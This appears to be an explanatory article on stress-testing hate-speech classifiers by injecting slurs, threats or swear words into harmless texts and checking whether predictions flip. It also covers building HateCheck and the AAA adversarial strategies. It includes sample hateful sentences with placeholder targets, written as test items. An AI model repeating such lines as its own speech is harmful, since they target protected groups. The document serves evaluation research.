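# Testing whether hate classifiers rely on surface cues by adding hateful or negative elements to text

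## What the test asks and the terms it uses

A hate classifier is a system that assigns text a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Platforms use these systems to pick out posts for removal or human review, and social scientists use them to estimate how much hate a large body of text contains. A classifier may reach the right label by tracking what a writer says about a group of people, but it may also often reach it by reacting to slurs, violent words and an angry tone. Both methods give the same label on most texts, so ordinary accuracy figures can't be used to tell them apart. An experimenter can tell them apart by adding a slur, a threat or some other negative element to a text without changing the correct label, then checking whether the prediction changes.

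Here is a harmless sentence about [GROUP], a stand-in for any real target:

> Two [GROUP] families moved into our street this spring.

And here is the same sentence with a threat in it:

> Two [GROUP] families moved into our street this spring, and whoever wrote "we will hurt every [GROUP] here" on their door did a vile thing.

The writer of the longer sentence mentions hostile words but threatens nobody. Philosophers of language distinguish mentioning such words, which means quoting or discussing them, from using them to attack someone. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. Neither sentence is hateful by that definition, so both have the gold label "not hateful". A gold label is one that follows from a written definition and that human annotators have confirmed.

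Suppose a classifier labels the short sentence "not hateful" and the long one "hateful". This change of prediction is called a flip. The threat is the injected element, and its violent wording probably caused the flip. Such wording is a surface cue, a word or tone that often accompanies hate but does not by itself make a text hateful. One flip is weak evidence, though, because the long sentence also has more words, a pair of quotation marks and a second mention of [GROUP], any of which could have changed the prediction. The experimenter therefore also needs a control edit, a harmless addition of about the same size, which can be made here by replacing "hurt" with "help" and "vile" with "kind". If the control version flips as well, the threat is no longer the best explanation. The flip rate is the share of pairs that flip when many are tested.

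### How a text becomes a label

Many hate classifiers compute a score s(x) for a text x, usually between 0 and 1, and label the text "hateful" when s(x) ≥ t, where t is a chosen threshold, and "not hateful" otherwise. Whether an edit flips the label therefore depends on the starting score. With t = 0.5, an addition that raises the score from 0.48 to 0.52 flips the label, while one that raises it from 0.05 to 0.45 does not, even though the second increase is ten times as large.

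A fine-tuned model learns from labelled examples how to score a text. Developers start with a language model already trained on general text, such as Google's BERT (2018), and train it further on posts that annotators have marked as hateful or not. Röttger and colleagues did this twice, once with 24,783 tweets and once with 99,996. In both collections, only about one tweet in twenty was hateful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier trained this way is never given the policy that guided the annotators, so it can learn only what the labelled examples have in common.

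Commercial moderation services let outsiders use a model but usually not inspect it. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, its free service returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. The hate category covers only protected groups, so hateful content about chess players, the guide's own example, counts as harassment. OpenAI also warns customers who build rules on the scores that they may have to recalibrate those rules as it upgrades the model, so a flip rate for such a service should be reported with the date of the test.

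Much of the older evidence comes from Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically in research. Its main score is for toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. Toxicity is different from hate, and a quoted threat might correctly raise a text's toxicity score. Testers of hate detection tend to use the service's separate "identity attack" score, but they set different thresholds for it. Röttger and colleagues use 0.5, while Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, use 0.7, so a text that scores 0.6 counts as hateful in the first study but not in the second. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement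 and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody can rerun the old tests on it.

A prompted language model receives its task as written instructions, and the form of its output depends on the prompt. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, take a written policy and a text, and return a conclusion with their reasoning. One prompt in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) defines hate speech and limits the answer to a single digit, 1 or 0, so there is no score to threshold. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four models for a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a rationale. Google's ShieldGemma also uses a written policy, but its score is the probability of "Yes" rather than "No" as the answer to whether a text violates that policy.

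Prompted models also differ in what they classify as hate. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that they often disagree markedly about the same content. If the prompt doesn't define hate, a flip may therefore reflect a model's broader notion of hate and have little to do with surface cues.

### Why hostile words predict hate so well

Hateful posts are rare, so researchers often search by keyword to find enough training examples. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) warns that this is likely to produce unrepresentative samples. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) uses the term "lexical bias" for one result, in which a classifier gives high toxicity scores to harmless texts because they contain terms that appear often in texts labelled toxic. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes the hate classifiers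 of its time as relying heavily on offensive words and the names of groups.

A classifier can learn to rely on a slur even when training works as intended. Training favours whatever lowers the error on the examples, and if nine in ten collected posts with [SLUR] are hateful, then [SLUR] is strong evidence of hate. But a classifier that relies on [SLUR] alone will also label the tenth post hateful, which it isn't.

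The standard check on a trained classifier does little to reveal whether it relies on surface cues. Developers set aside part of the data, often a fifth, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part they set aside. But *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, explains that a shortcut present in the whole collection is equally present in both parts.

An invented example shows how much accuracy on a held-out set can hide. Suppose the set has 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, and that 90 of the hateful posts and 20 of the 900 harmless ones contain a slur or a threat. The crude rule "slur or threat means hateful" is 97% accurate, missing only 10 hateful posts, but it wrongly flags all 20 harmless posts that contain a slur or a threat.

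Those 20 posts provide the evidence. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, collects examples that contain the cue but whose correct label isn't the one that usually goes with it. It then checks whether the model still predicts the usual label, and whether it does so more often than in examples without the cue. Ordinary data may contain few such texts, and they differ from other texts in many ways besides the cue. Adding the cue to existing texts solves both problems, because the experimenter can make as many pairs of original and edited texts as needed and keep the rest of each text the same.

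It is less clear how far this account applies to prompted language models, which need not have been trained on a hate dataset sampled by keyword. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) argues that explicit definitions and step-by-step reasoning reduce keyword matching. Chance and Chang found a weaker effect on posts containing slurs, where supplying definitions changed models' justifications more than their decisions. The general-purpose models in their audit date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it does mean that a model given a definition in the prompt still needs to be tested.

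### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

A label-preserving edit changes a text but leaves its gold label correct. The quoted threat and its harmless control are both label-preserving edits. A label-changing edit is a small change that makes a different gold label correct. For example, replacing "did a vile thing" with "had the right idea" makes the text approve of the threat instead of condemning it. The text becomes hateful, although the edit adds no violent words.

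| What follows "Two [GROUP] families moved into our street this spring" | Gold label | Label from a rule that looks only for violent words |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | not hateful | not hateful |
| …and whoever wrote "we will hurt every [GROUP] here" on their door did a vile thing | not hateful | hateful |
| …and whoever wrote "we will help every [GROUP] here" on their door did a kind thing | not hateful | not hateful |
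| …and whoever wrote "we will hurt every [GROUP] here" on their door had the right idea | hateful | hateful |

A label-preserving edit should not change the prediction. If it does, the classifier is sensitive to something that should not matter. A label-changing edit should change the prediction, and a classifier whose prediction stays the same is insensitive to something that should matter. In the table, the word-spotting rule gives the same answer whether the writer condemns the threat or applauds it.

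Neither edit is enough alone. A classifier that labelled everything "not hateful" would never change its answer after a label-preserving edit, but it would be useless. SiftNinja, a commercial service that Röttger and colleagues tested in January 2021, came close to this. It classified 86.6% of their non-hateful texts correctly, but only 9.0% of their hateful ones. If its answers had stayed the same when threats were added, that would not have shown that it worked well.

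Label-preserving additions can also lower a classifier's score. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) describes a 2018 finding that adding a positive word such as "love" to an offensive post was enough to lower the score Perspective API gave it, even though the post remained offensive.

### Where the method came from

The idea of adding text that should make no difference came to hate detection from other language tasks. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took Wikipedia passages and added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, a measure of overlap between the given and the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Human readers' scores fell only 3.4 points in a milder version of the test, which picked the added sentence at random.

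In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested systems that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which leaves its relation to the first unchanged but introduces "not", a word the systems had come to associate with contradiction. The system that had scored best on the original sentences dropped from 74.2% to 39.5% accuracy, where random guessing gives 33%. This is the closest precedent for the hate test because the added text was itself a surface cue for one of the labels.

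In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a general toolkit that includes tests where the prediction should stay the same and tests where it should move in a known direction. When they added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets addressed to airlines, Google's commercial sentiment service rated the tweet noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. They also wrote sentences that contrast the author's opinion with other people's, such as "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional", and the five models they tested failed on between 30% and 68% of them. A classifier that cannot identify whose opinion counts in such sentences is unlikely to handle a quoted threat correctly.

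*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets, for which experts made small changes to test items from ten datasets, typically so that the correct answer changed. Model performance fell by as much as 25% on the edited items. Röttger and colleagues drew on both CheckList and contrast sets to build HateCheck, a suite of functional tests. Each test is a set of short texts that check one ability and share one gold label.

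### Who bears the errors

A classifier that follows surface cues fails people in two opposite ways. The first is that it flags those who report, quote or reclaim hateful words. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite Black activists who said that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism. Staff at organisations that monitor online hate told Röttger and colleagues that systems also flag counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate, often by quoting a hateful remark to call out its author.

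Classifiers do no better on reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang compared nine systems with the judgement of annotators from those groups. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the slur that Black speakers have reclaimed.

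A cue-driven classifier also fails people targeted by hate that contains no slur, threat or swear word. "[GROUP] belong in a zoo" has no violent word, but it is dehumanisation, the description or treatment of people as less than fully human. The two BERT models that Röttger and colleagues trained correctly classified 71.4% and 61.4% of such implicit hate, compared with 88.6% and 90.7% of open statements of hatred. Adding threats to harmless text can't reveal these misses, so the tester has to start from hateful text that lacks the usual cues.

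Newer models make far fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors are spread unevenly across target groups. All four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 scored above 95% on HateCheck, averaged over hateful and non-hateful texts. Two of them still missed hateful statements about women more often than identically worded statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' rationales often attributed the missed statements to personal dislike, and in some rationales a statement about women counted as hate only if it included slurs, dehumanisation or incitement to violence.

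## Which additions leave the correct label unchanged

Adding a slur or a threat to a harmless text usually makes it hateful. For example, adding "and we should burn them out" to the sentence about the two [GROUP] families who moved into the street turns it into a call for violence against people because of their group. This edit changes the correct label to hateful, so an experimenter who counted a new prediction of "hateful" as an error would be marking a correct answer wrong.

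The experimenter has to show that the addition leaves the correct label unchanged, which depends on how the label is defined. One way to keep it unchanged is to add hostile words that don't attack a protected group. The other is to test a label that the hostile words don't affect, for example by adding a threat to a text that annotators judge only for dehumanisation.

### Hostile words that attack no protected group

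HateCheck counts only abuse of protected groups as hate. Röttger and colleagues define these groups by age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. A text labeled "not hateful" therefore keeps that label if the addition abuses nobody, or abuses somebody or something outside these groups.

Eleven of HateCheck's 29 functional tests consist of such texts, which are good candidates for additions. Some of the texts abuse nobody. The writer may quote hate to condemn it, refer to it ("You have to stop calling [GROUP] disgusting") or negate it ("No [GROUP] deserves to die"). The writer may also reclaim a slur, use a homonym of one (such as "queer" meaning "strange") or swear only to vent frustration. Other texts are abusive, but towards an object ("All cocktails like these are vile"), a private individual ("I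 will hurt you") or a profession ("Artists are parasites to our society").

These texts stand alone and average about nine words, and some of them can change the correct label when attached to another text. On its own, "I will hurt you" doesn't suggest that "you" belongs to a protected group. After a sentence about two [GROUP] families, though, a reader could easily take "you" to mean the families. Even "I will hurt whoever stole my bike" is risky there, because it can hint that the families stole it. "My brother is late again and I'm going to kill him" is safer, because the brother has nothing to do with the families.

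Reclaimed slurs need similar care, because the text itself has to show that the speaker belongs to the group. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs and homonyms because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. In a language without them, experimenters have to rely on quotation, negation and a change of target.

Definitions also differ on who is protected. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 41,255 hateful and non-hateful texts written by trained annotators. It defines hate as abusive speech targeting group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation, but excludes abuse of men, white people and heterosexuals. Under this definition, adding a threat against men to a non-hateful text doesn't change its label. HateCheck's list of protected characteristics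 includes sex and exempts no group, so on a literal reading the same threat would make the text hateful.

Some cases have no agreed label. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because they found no agreement among their interviewees or in earlier research on when a joke is hateful. Testers should also drop any addition that leaves informed people divided over the label, since a changed prediction would not show that the classifier relied on a surface cue.

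The dataset by Vidgen and colleagues can also supply additions, although its edits, about 15,000 in total, were meant to change the label. To make a hateful text harmless, annotators often redirected the attack at a target such as "the local council", negated it, or quoted it and commented on it. The edited text still contains most of the hostile words, and an experimenter can attach it to another harmless text. In 18 cases the edit failed to change the label, which the team noticed only after finishing the paper. Each edited text therefore needs its own check, since even trained annotators can misjudge how an edit affects the label.

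### A label that the hostile words don't affect

An added threat against [GROUP] is hateful, but it may leave a more specific label unchanged. From the second round of data collection onwards, Vidgen and colleagues labelled every hateful text as one of five types. The examples below are shortened from *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024), which reused their dataset to study dehumanisation.

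| Type of hate | Definition | Example | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | explicitly attacks, demonises, demeans or insults a group | "I absolutely hate hearing [GROUP] talk" | 9,907 |
| Animosity | abuses a group in an implicit or subtle way | "Are there a lot of [GROUP]?", followed by a suggestion to go elsewhere | 3,439 |
| Threatening language | intends, supports or encourages harm to a group or its members | a call to "kill all the [GROUP] off" | 606 |
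| Support for hateful entities | glorifies, justifies or supports hateful actions, events, organisations, tropes or people | a wish to have lived in Nazi Germany | 207 |
| Dehumanisation | perceives or treats people as less than human | "I got attacked by a stupid [GROUP] rat" | 906 |

Suppose annotators judge texts only for dehumanisation, and the starting text is "I absolutely hate hearing [GROUP] talk". The text is hateful, but it doesn't describe anyone as less than human. If the experimenter adds "and somebody should hurt them", the text becomes more hateful, but its correct label is still "not dehumanising". A classifier that now predicts "dehumanising" has probably reacted to the violence.

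An added threat needs careful wording. *Dismissals for Social Media Hate Speech in South Africa*, a study of legal decisions about racist posts, describes an extreme form of dehumanisation in which people become "vermin" to be "exterminated". "Exterminate" suggests pest control, so adding it could change the correct label, whereas adding "hurt" or "shoot" would not.

This method also depends on how many labels a text can have. In the dataset by Vidgen and colleagues, each text is labelled with at most one type of hate. One label is enough for "We will hurt every [GROUP] here", but "We will hurt every [GROUP] rat here" is both a threat and a dehumanising comparison. The annotator has to choose one, and the five definitions don't give either type priority. So adding a threat to a dehumanising text may change its gold label from "dehumanisation" to "threatening language", even though the comparison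 with rats remains.

In a multi-label scheme, annotators answer a separate yes-or-no question for each type of hate. Adding a threat to dehumanising text then changes the answer for threats but leaves the answer for dehumanisation at "yes". Vidgen and colleagues left multi-label training to future work.

The same problem affects anyone who reuses single-label data. Saffari and colleagues tested language models on 906 dehumanising texts and 906 other hateful texts, 36 of them threats. If one of those threats also compared people to animals, a model that labelled it dehumanising would be marked wrong. With only 36 threats, the effect on their results must be small. But an experiment that adds a threat to every text could have this problem in every pair, so annotators should judge separately whether each text is dehumanising.

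### What makes a text dehumanising

Many researchers start from a model by the psychologist Nick Haslam, who distinguishes two senses of being human in *Dehumanization* (2006). One consists of traits that only humans have, and the other of traits that make up human nature, whether or not animals share them. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives everyday examples. People tend to see politeness as unique to humans but not part of human nature, curiosity as part of human nature but not unique to humans, imagination as both, and timidity as neither.

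In Haslam's account, animalistic dehumanisation denies people uniquely human traits and so represents them as animals, while mechanistic dehumanisation denies them human nature and so represents them as objects or machines. He also argues that dehumanisation does not require conflict or an extremely negative view of the other person, so an angry tone is neither necessary nor sufficient for a text to be dehumanising.

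Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Explicit*, turned this model into labels for English and German posts from Twitter and Reddit. They divided each form into explicit and implicit cases:

- Explicit animalistic dehumanisation compares people to animals or subhuman creatures, and the implicit form describes them as uncivil, irrational, childlike or lacking morals.
- Explicit mechanistic dehumanisation compares people to machines or objects, and the implicit form describes them as cold, rigid, superficial or lacking agency.

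Under this scheme, "[GROUP] are childish in their decisions" is dehumanising, although it contains no slur, threat or swear word. "I can't stand [GROUP]" is more hostile but not dehumanising, because it doesn't deny the group a human trait. An experimenter can therefore add dislike to a text without changing the label, but not a claim that the group is irrational or cold.

An animal word alone doesn't change the label either. Assenmacher and colleagues point out that calling a man strong like a lion or calling an athlete a machine is a compliment. Such praise makes a good addition because it contains a word that a classifier might associate with dehumanisation. It should describe one person, though, since praising a whole group's strength can repeat a stereotype.

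Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, used a much broader definition. They labelled a text dehumanising if it contained a negative evaluation of a target group, denial of agency, moral disgust, an animal metaphor or objectification. One example they gave annotators simply stated hatred for a religious group. Under this definition, adding "I can't stand [GROUP]" does change the label. The difference affects many texts, since negative evaluations made up 29% of the 55 texts in which both annotators found dehumanisation.

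Engelmann and colleagues' definition of dehumanisation also covers insults to individuals, such as calling a man "as dumb as a rock". Adding that insult to a text would leave it "not hateful" under HateCheck's definition but make it dehumanising under theirs. Adding a report that somebody else was dehumanised would still leave the label unchanged, because they did not count such reports as dehumanising.

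The five categories draw on *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020), which looked for linguistic signs of dehumanisation in decades of newspaper text. A negative tone can be a useful sign when averaged over thousands of articles, but it is a poor criterion for a single sentence, because people often dislike others they regard as fully human. The scheme by Assenmacher and colleagues suits this test better because it separates hostility from the denial of humanity.

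### Whether an animal slur denies anyone's humanity

"[GROUP] are rats" insults a group and compares it to animals. Adding it makes a text dehumanising under the definitions of Vidgen, Assenmacher and Engelmann, so a test of dehumanisation can't use it as the injected slur. But psychologists disagree about whether such slurs deny people's humanity or only express dislike.

In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, Enock and Over (2023) tested how the slurs affect readers. They had 208 British adults read ten quotations about each of two invented political parties. Most of the quotations came from people reluctant to vote for the party. For one party, seven of the quotations called its members rats, snakes, cockroaches or other animals. The quotations about the other party were similar but mentioned no animals.

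Participants then rated the members of each party on 20 traits and said how far they would endorse harming them. The traits separated humanness from likeability. For example, "cultured" and "corrupt" are both uniquely human, but only "cultured" is desirable. If the slurs had made readers deny the members' humanity, ratings should have fallen on both desirable and undesirable uniquely human traits.

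The slurs made participants see group members as less desirable and endorse more harm to them, but not see them as less human. In a second study, Enock and Over used emotions instead of traits and found the same pattern. Participants attributed desirable emotions to the members less and undesirable ones more, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human.

Enock and Over add that propagandists who have called their victims animals have also called them criminals and traitors, words that make most sense when applied to humans. A Nazi children's book compared both Jews and non-Jews to mushrooms, but only Jews to poisonous ones. On this view, propagandists use such comparisons to make people hate a group, and need not believe the comparisons themselves.

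Other researchers think that many speakers mean the comparison literally. Their strongest evidence concerns blatant dehumanisation, the open denial that a group is fully human. *The Ascent of Man* introduced a way to measure it, based on the popular picture of evolution as a march of progress. The review *Darker Demons of Our Nature* reports that blatant dehumanisation predicts aggressive attitudes and behaviour even after accounting for dislike and for subtler forms of dehumanisation, which suggests that it is more than strong dislike.

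These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Enock and Over varied what people read, so their experiment shows what the slurs caused, but only for invented parties and after a short reading. The research on blatant dehumanisation measures what people already believe about real groups, so it can't show that slurs produced those beliefs. A speaker might sincerely regard a group as subhuman while listeners learn only to dislike it.

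The dispute affects labelling only if the definition depends on what the writer believes or what the reader comes to believe. Annotators can't observe those beliefs, but they can observe whether a text compares people to animals to degrade them. If the definition is based on that comparison, they can assign a gold label without settling the dispute.

### How an "offensive" class changes which additions are safe

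Some classifiers have a third label for texts that are rude but not hateful. In *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, Kim (2025) revised HateCheck and a later extension of it to fit such a scheme. In the revised version, HateCheck-XR, a text is hateful if it attacks a protected characteristic, offensive if it doesn't but contains swearing or insults, and clean otherwise. Positive statements that contain swearing, such as "This is f***ing cool!", are therefore labeled offensive.

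Three annotators relabelled 254 texts from the doubtful categories. Many of the texts that HateCheck had treated simply as non-hateful turned out to be offensive:

- All the non-hateful swearing became offensive.
- So did 66 of the 81 reclaimed slurs. The other 15 all used "queer", which Kim treats as a normal word by now.
- So did 50 of the 62 attacks on groups outside the protected list, such as professions.

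Counter-speech, negated hate and homonyms of slurs stayed clean, as did most complaints about objects, such as "I hate pizza".

If a classifier's labels are "hateful", "offensive" and "clean", adding a swear word to a clean text should change its prediction to "offensive", so that change doesn't count as a flip. The experimenter can still test swear words by merging "offensive" and "clean" into "not hateful" before counting flips, or by starting from a text that is already offensive, where another swear word doesn't change the correct label. Assenmacher and colleagues avoid the problem by asking about offensiveness and dehumanisation separately, so a swear word can change one answer without affecting the other.

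Merging labels can also hide differences the experimenter wants to test. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, give the example of a scheme that labels both reclaimed and hostile slurs "profanity". A test that uses this as the gold label cannot show whether a classifier tells the two uses apart.

Writing a clear definition is hard even for specialists. Agarwal and colleagues asked an expert on hateful content to assess three structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric, two written by AI systems and one the researchers adapted by hand from published work. The expert gave all three 1 out of 5 for clarity, the lowest possible mark. This was one person's judgement, but it is a good reason to record whether each kind of addition changes the correct label, and why, instead of relying on the definition alone.

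The table below does this for additions to the sentence about the [GROUP] families, assuming that the additions are the writer's own words. Before any addition, the sentence is "not hateful" under Röttger's definition, "clean" under Kim's and "not dehumanising" under Assenmacher's. The columns follow the same order.

| Addition | "Not hateful" | "Clean" | "Not dehumanising" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Depends on the target. "I'll hurt them" changes it, but "I'll kill my brother if he's late" keeps it. | Changes it. A threat to the families is hateful, and one to the brother is offensive. | Keeps it. "I'll hurt them" doesn't describe anyone as an animal or a thing. |
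| Slur | Depends on the use. "Typical [SLUR]" changes it, but "I'm a proud [SLUR] myself" keeps it. | Depends on the word. "I'm queer myself" keeps it, but most other reclaimed slurs change it. | Depends on the meaning. "They're rats" changes it, but a slur that implies no animal or object keeps it. |
| Swear word | Keeps it if it attacks nobody, as in "what a f***ing cold spring". | Changes it. The same remark about the weather is offensive. | Keeps it. The remark doesn't describe any person. |
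| Negative stance | Depends on the target. "I can't stand them" changes it, but "I can't stand the parking" keeps it. | Depends on the target. The complaint about parking keeps it, but an insult to a person changes it. | Depends on the claim. "I can't stand them" keeps it, but "they're irrational" changes it. Under Engelmann's definition, both change it. |

Most additions that would change the label leave it unchanged if the writer quotes them to condemn them. The label is less certain if the writer quotes them without condemning them. For example, "Somebody wrote 'we will hurt every [GROUP] here' on their door" could be a worried neighbour's report or a way of passing the threat on. HateCheck's quotation tests contain only denouncements, and an experimenter who wants an undisputed gold label should also have the writer condemn the threat.

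## Writing the altered texts and checking their labels

After choosing an addition that should keep the gold label, an experimenter still has to write the altered texts and have people confirm their labels. The work goes in this order:

1. Pick original texts that the classifier already labels correctly.
2. Choose the injected element, such as a threat or a swear word.
3. Choose its form: an inserted word, an added clause, a sentence before or after the original, or a quotation frame.
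4. Write a control edit of the same form and length.
5. Have people relabel the edited texts and the controls.
6. Discard every pair whose label is in doubt.

The classifier has to label the original texts correctly, because a harmless text it already labels hateful can't flip to "hateful" when a threat is added. A wrong starting label can also make a classifier look better than it is. *AAA* (Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2021) quotes abusive tweets without endorsing them, so the correct label becomes "non-abusive". On one dataset, the classifier that did best on these quotations had missed 45.5% of the abusive tweets in their original form. Some of its correct answers therefore came from missing the abuse rather than recognizing the quotation. Different classifiers get different originals right, so a comparison between them should use originals that all of them label correctly.

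Inserting a single word changes the text least, but few hostile words fit into a harmless sentence without attacking somebody. A clause can specify who is hostile to whom, but it makes the text longer. A separate sentence leaves the original intact, but a pronoun in it may refer back to the group. A quotation frame, such as "The coward who wrote '…' deserves a fine", can hold almost any threat or slur, but it also adds quotation marks and the framing words.

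The control edit should match the real edit in all these respects and lack only the hostility. A related kind of edit keeps the hostility and changes only how the writer expresses it. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Pandey and Mukherjee, 2023) describes such edits in HatemojiCheck, a test suite for hate expressed with emoji. Some of the suite's edits replace an emoji with words that mean the same, so a change in the prediction suggests that the classifier is responding to the emoji itself.

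Annotators should see each edited text without its original, since they could guess from the original which label the experimenter hopes for. If they reject a text, the experimenter should discard its control too, so that the two sets still match.

### One original and four variants

A written rule makes relabelling easier to check. *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) breaks a hate speech policy into parts that annotators can mark in a text. A hateful threat needs a target, a protected characteristic of that target and threatening speech. If the text also contains a negative stance, meaning the writer rejects the message, it isn't hateful.

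The table applies this rule to four variants of "The [GROUP] bakery on our road opens at six", which is not hateful.

| Variant | Form | What annotators would mark | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The [GROUP] bakery on our f***ing endless road opens at six. | Inserted word | No threat or insult to anyone, since the swearing describes a road | Not hateful |
| The [GROUP] bakery on our road opens at six. I'll smash my alarm clock if it fails again. | Sentence after | Threatening speech, but no person or group as its target | Not hateful |
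| The [GROUP] bakery on our road opens at six, and the coward who sprayed "[GROUP] should be shot" on its shutters deserves a fine. | Clause with a quotation frame | Target, protected characteristic, threatening speech and negative stance | Not hateful |
| The [GROUP] bakery on our road opens at six. Somebody should burn it down. | Sentence after | Threatening speech, but the target may be the building or its owners | Disputed |

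The fourth variant must be removed because one annotator may read it as a complaint about an early, noisy business, and another as a call to attack the owners for being [GROUP]. Applying the rule shows where the two annotators disagree but doesn't settle which reading is right.

A control for the third variant needs to replace only three words, "coward" with "artist", "shot" with "thanked" and "fine" with "prize". The length, the quotation marks and the second mention of [GROUP] stay the same.

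### Building HateCheck

HateCheck is the best-documented example of this kind of work. Röttger and colleagues began by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Most of the employees had been targets of online hate, and most had no technical background. The interviewers asked them what moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal system could do. The most common concern was that systems flag counter-speech.

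The review and the interviews produced 59 candidate functions, meaning abilities a classifier should have. The team kept 29 that could be tested on a single English text, without images or surrounding conversation, and whose texts had a clear gold label.

The team wrote every non-hateful text by changing a hateful one as little as possible. For example, "I hate [GROUP]" became "I love [GROUP]".

Most of the texts come from templates with a slot for a group or a slur, marked [IDENTITY] or [SLUR]. The team filled the slots for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The 460 templates produced 3,495 texts, with equal numbers for each group. The team wrote another 406 texts individually, for a total of 3,901. The lead author wrote most of the material, and two co-authors reviewed all of it.

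Ten annotators then checked the labels. They spent the first week in training, which included a trial set of 100 texts with individual feedback. In the second week, each labelled about 2,000 texts, so every text received five independent labels.

The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of annotator pairs that agree on a text, averaged over all texts, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. About 68% of the texts were hateful, so chance agreement was roughly 0.68² + 0.32², or 0.57. HateCheck's kappa of 0.93 therefore means that about 97% of annotator pairs agreed.

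At least four of the five annotators confirmed the intended label for all but 22 texts. The team removed every text from the templates that produced those 22, because removing only the 22 would have left some groups with fewer tests than others. This removed 173 texts in total and left 3,728. An experimenter who fills one template with several groups should remove whole templates too.

### What short templates leave out

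HateCheck's texts are short, and each isolates one kind of expression. For example, the suite tests slurs and swearing separately, never in the same text. Real posts often combine the two, and may also depend on an earlier message or on a stereotype about one group. A template can't contain such a stereotype if it has to work for seven groups.

The annotators could flag a text as unrealistic, and no text received more than one flag. But the team gave "nonsensical" as its example of unrealistic, so the annotators may not have flagged texts that made sense but didn't resemble anything people post.

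The wording of the templates can also affect a classifier's score. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used a language model to write new texts for 24 of HateCheck's functions, leaving out the five about spelling. HateBERT, a classifier trained on offensive posts, was less accurate on the new texts than on HateCheck's for 10 of the 13 hateful functions, by as much as 30 percentage points. For seven of the 11 non-hateful functions, it was less accurate on HateCheck's texts.

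HateBERT predicted "hateful" more often on HateCheck regardless of the gold label. Blunt template sentences like those in HateCheck may therefore start closer to the decision threshold, where a small addition can flip the predicted label. A flip rate measured on templates may not hold for ordinary posts.

### Other ways of making the texts

An experimenter who needs longer or more realistic texts can choose between three other methods. The table compares them with templates.

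| Method | Realism | Control over what changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Low, because the sentences are short and generic | High, because the writer picks every word | Moderate. HateCheck took three weeks to write and two to annotate |
| Real posts with automatic additions | Fairly high, though the parts may not fit together | Moderate, because the additions are known but the posts vary | Low once the additions exist |
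| Edits by trained people | High | Moderate, because each writer chooses the edit | High. The dataset by Vidgen and colleagues took 20 annotators and about four months |
| Texts from a language model | Mixed, because the texts are fluent but often mild | Low, because the model may miss the instruction | Low for writing, but people still have to check the labels |

#### Real posts with automatic additions

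AAA, short for Adversarial Attacks against Abuse, builds hard cases out of the training and test data that a developer already has. It therefore adapts to whatever definition of abuse the data follow. Calabrese and colleagues designed four strategies:

- **Quoting abuse.** The tool places an abusive post inside a quotation frame, which makes it non-abusive.
- **Adding abuse.** It puts an abusive post in front of a harmless one, which makes the whole text abusive.
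- **Adding harmless cues.** It appends between one and five hashtags to an abusive post, using words typical of non-abusive posts. The text stays abusive.
- **Adding abusive cues.** It appends between one and five hashtags to a harmless post, using words typical of abusive posts. The text stays harmless.

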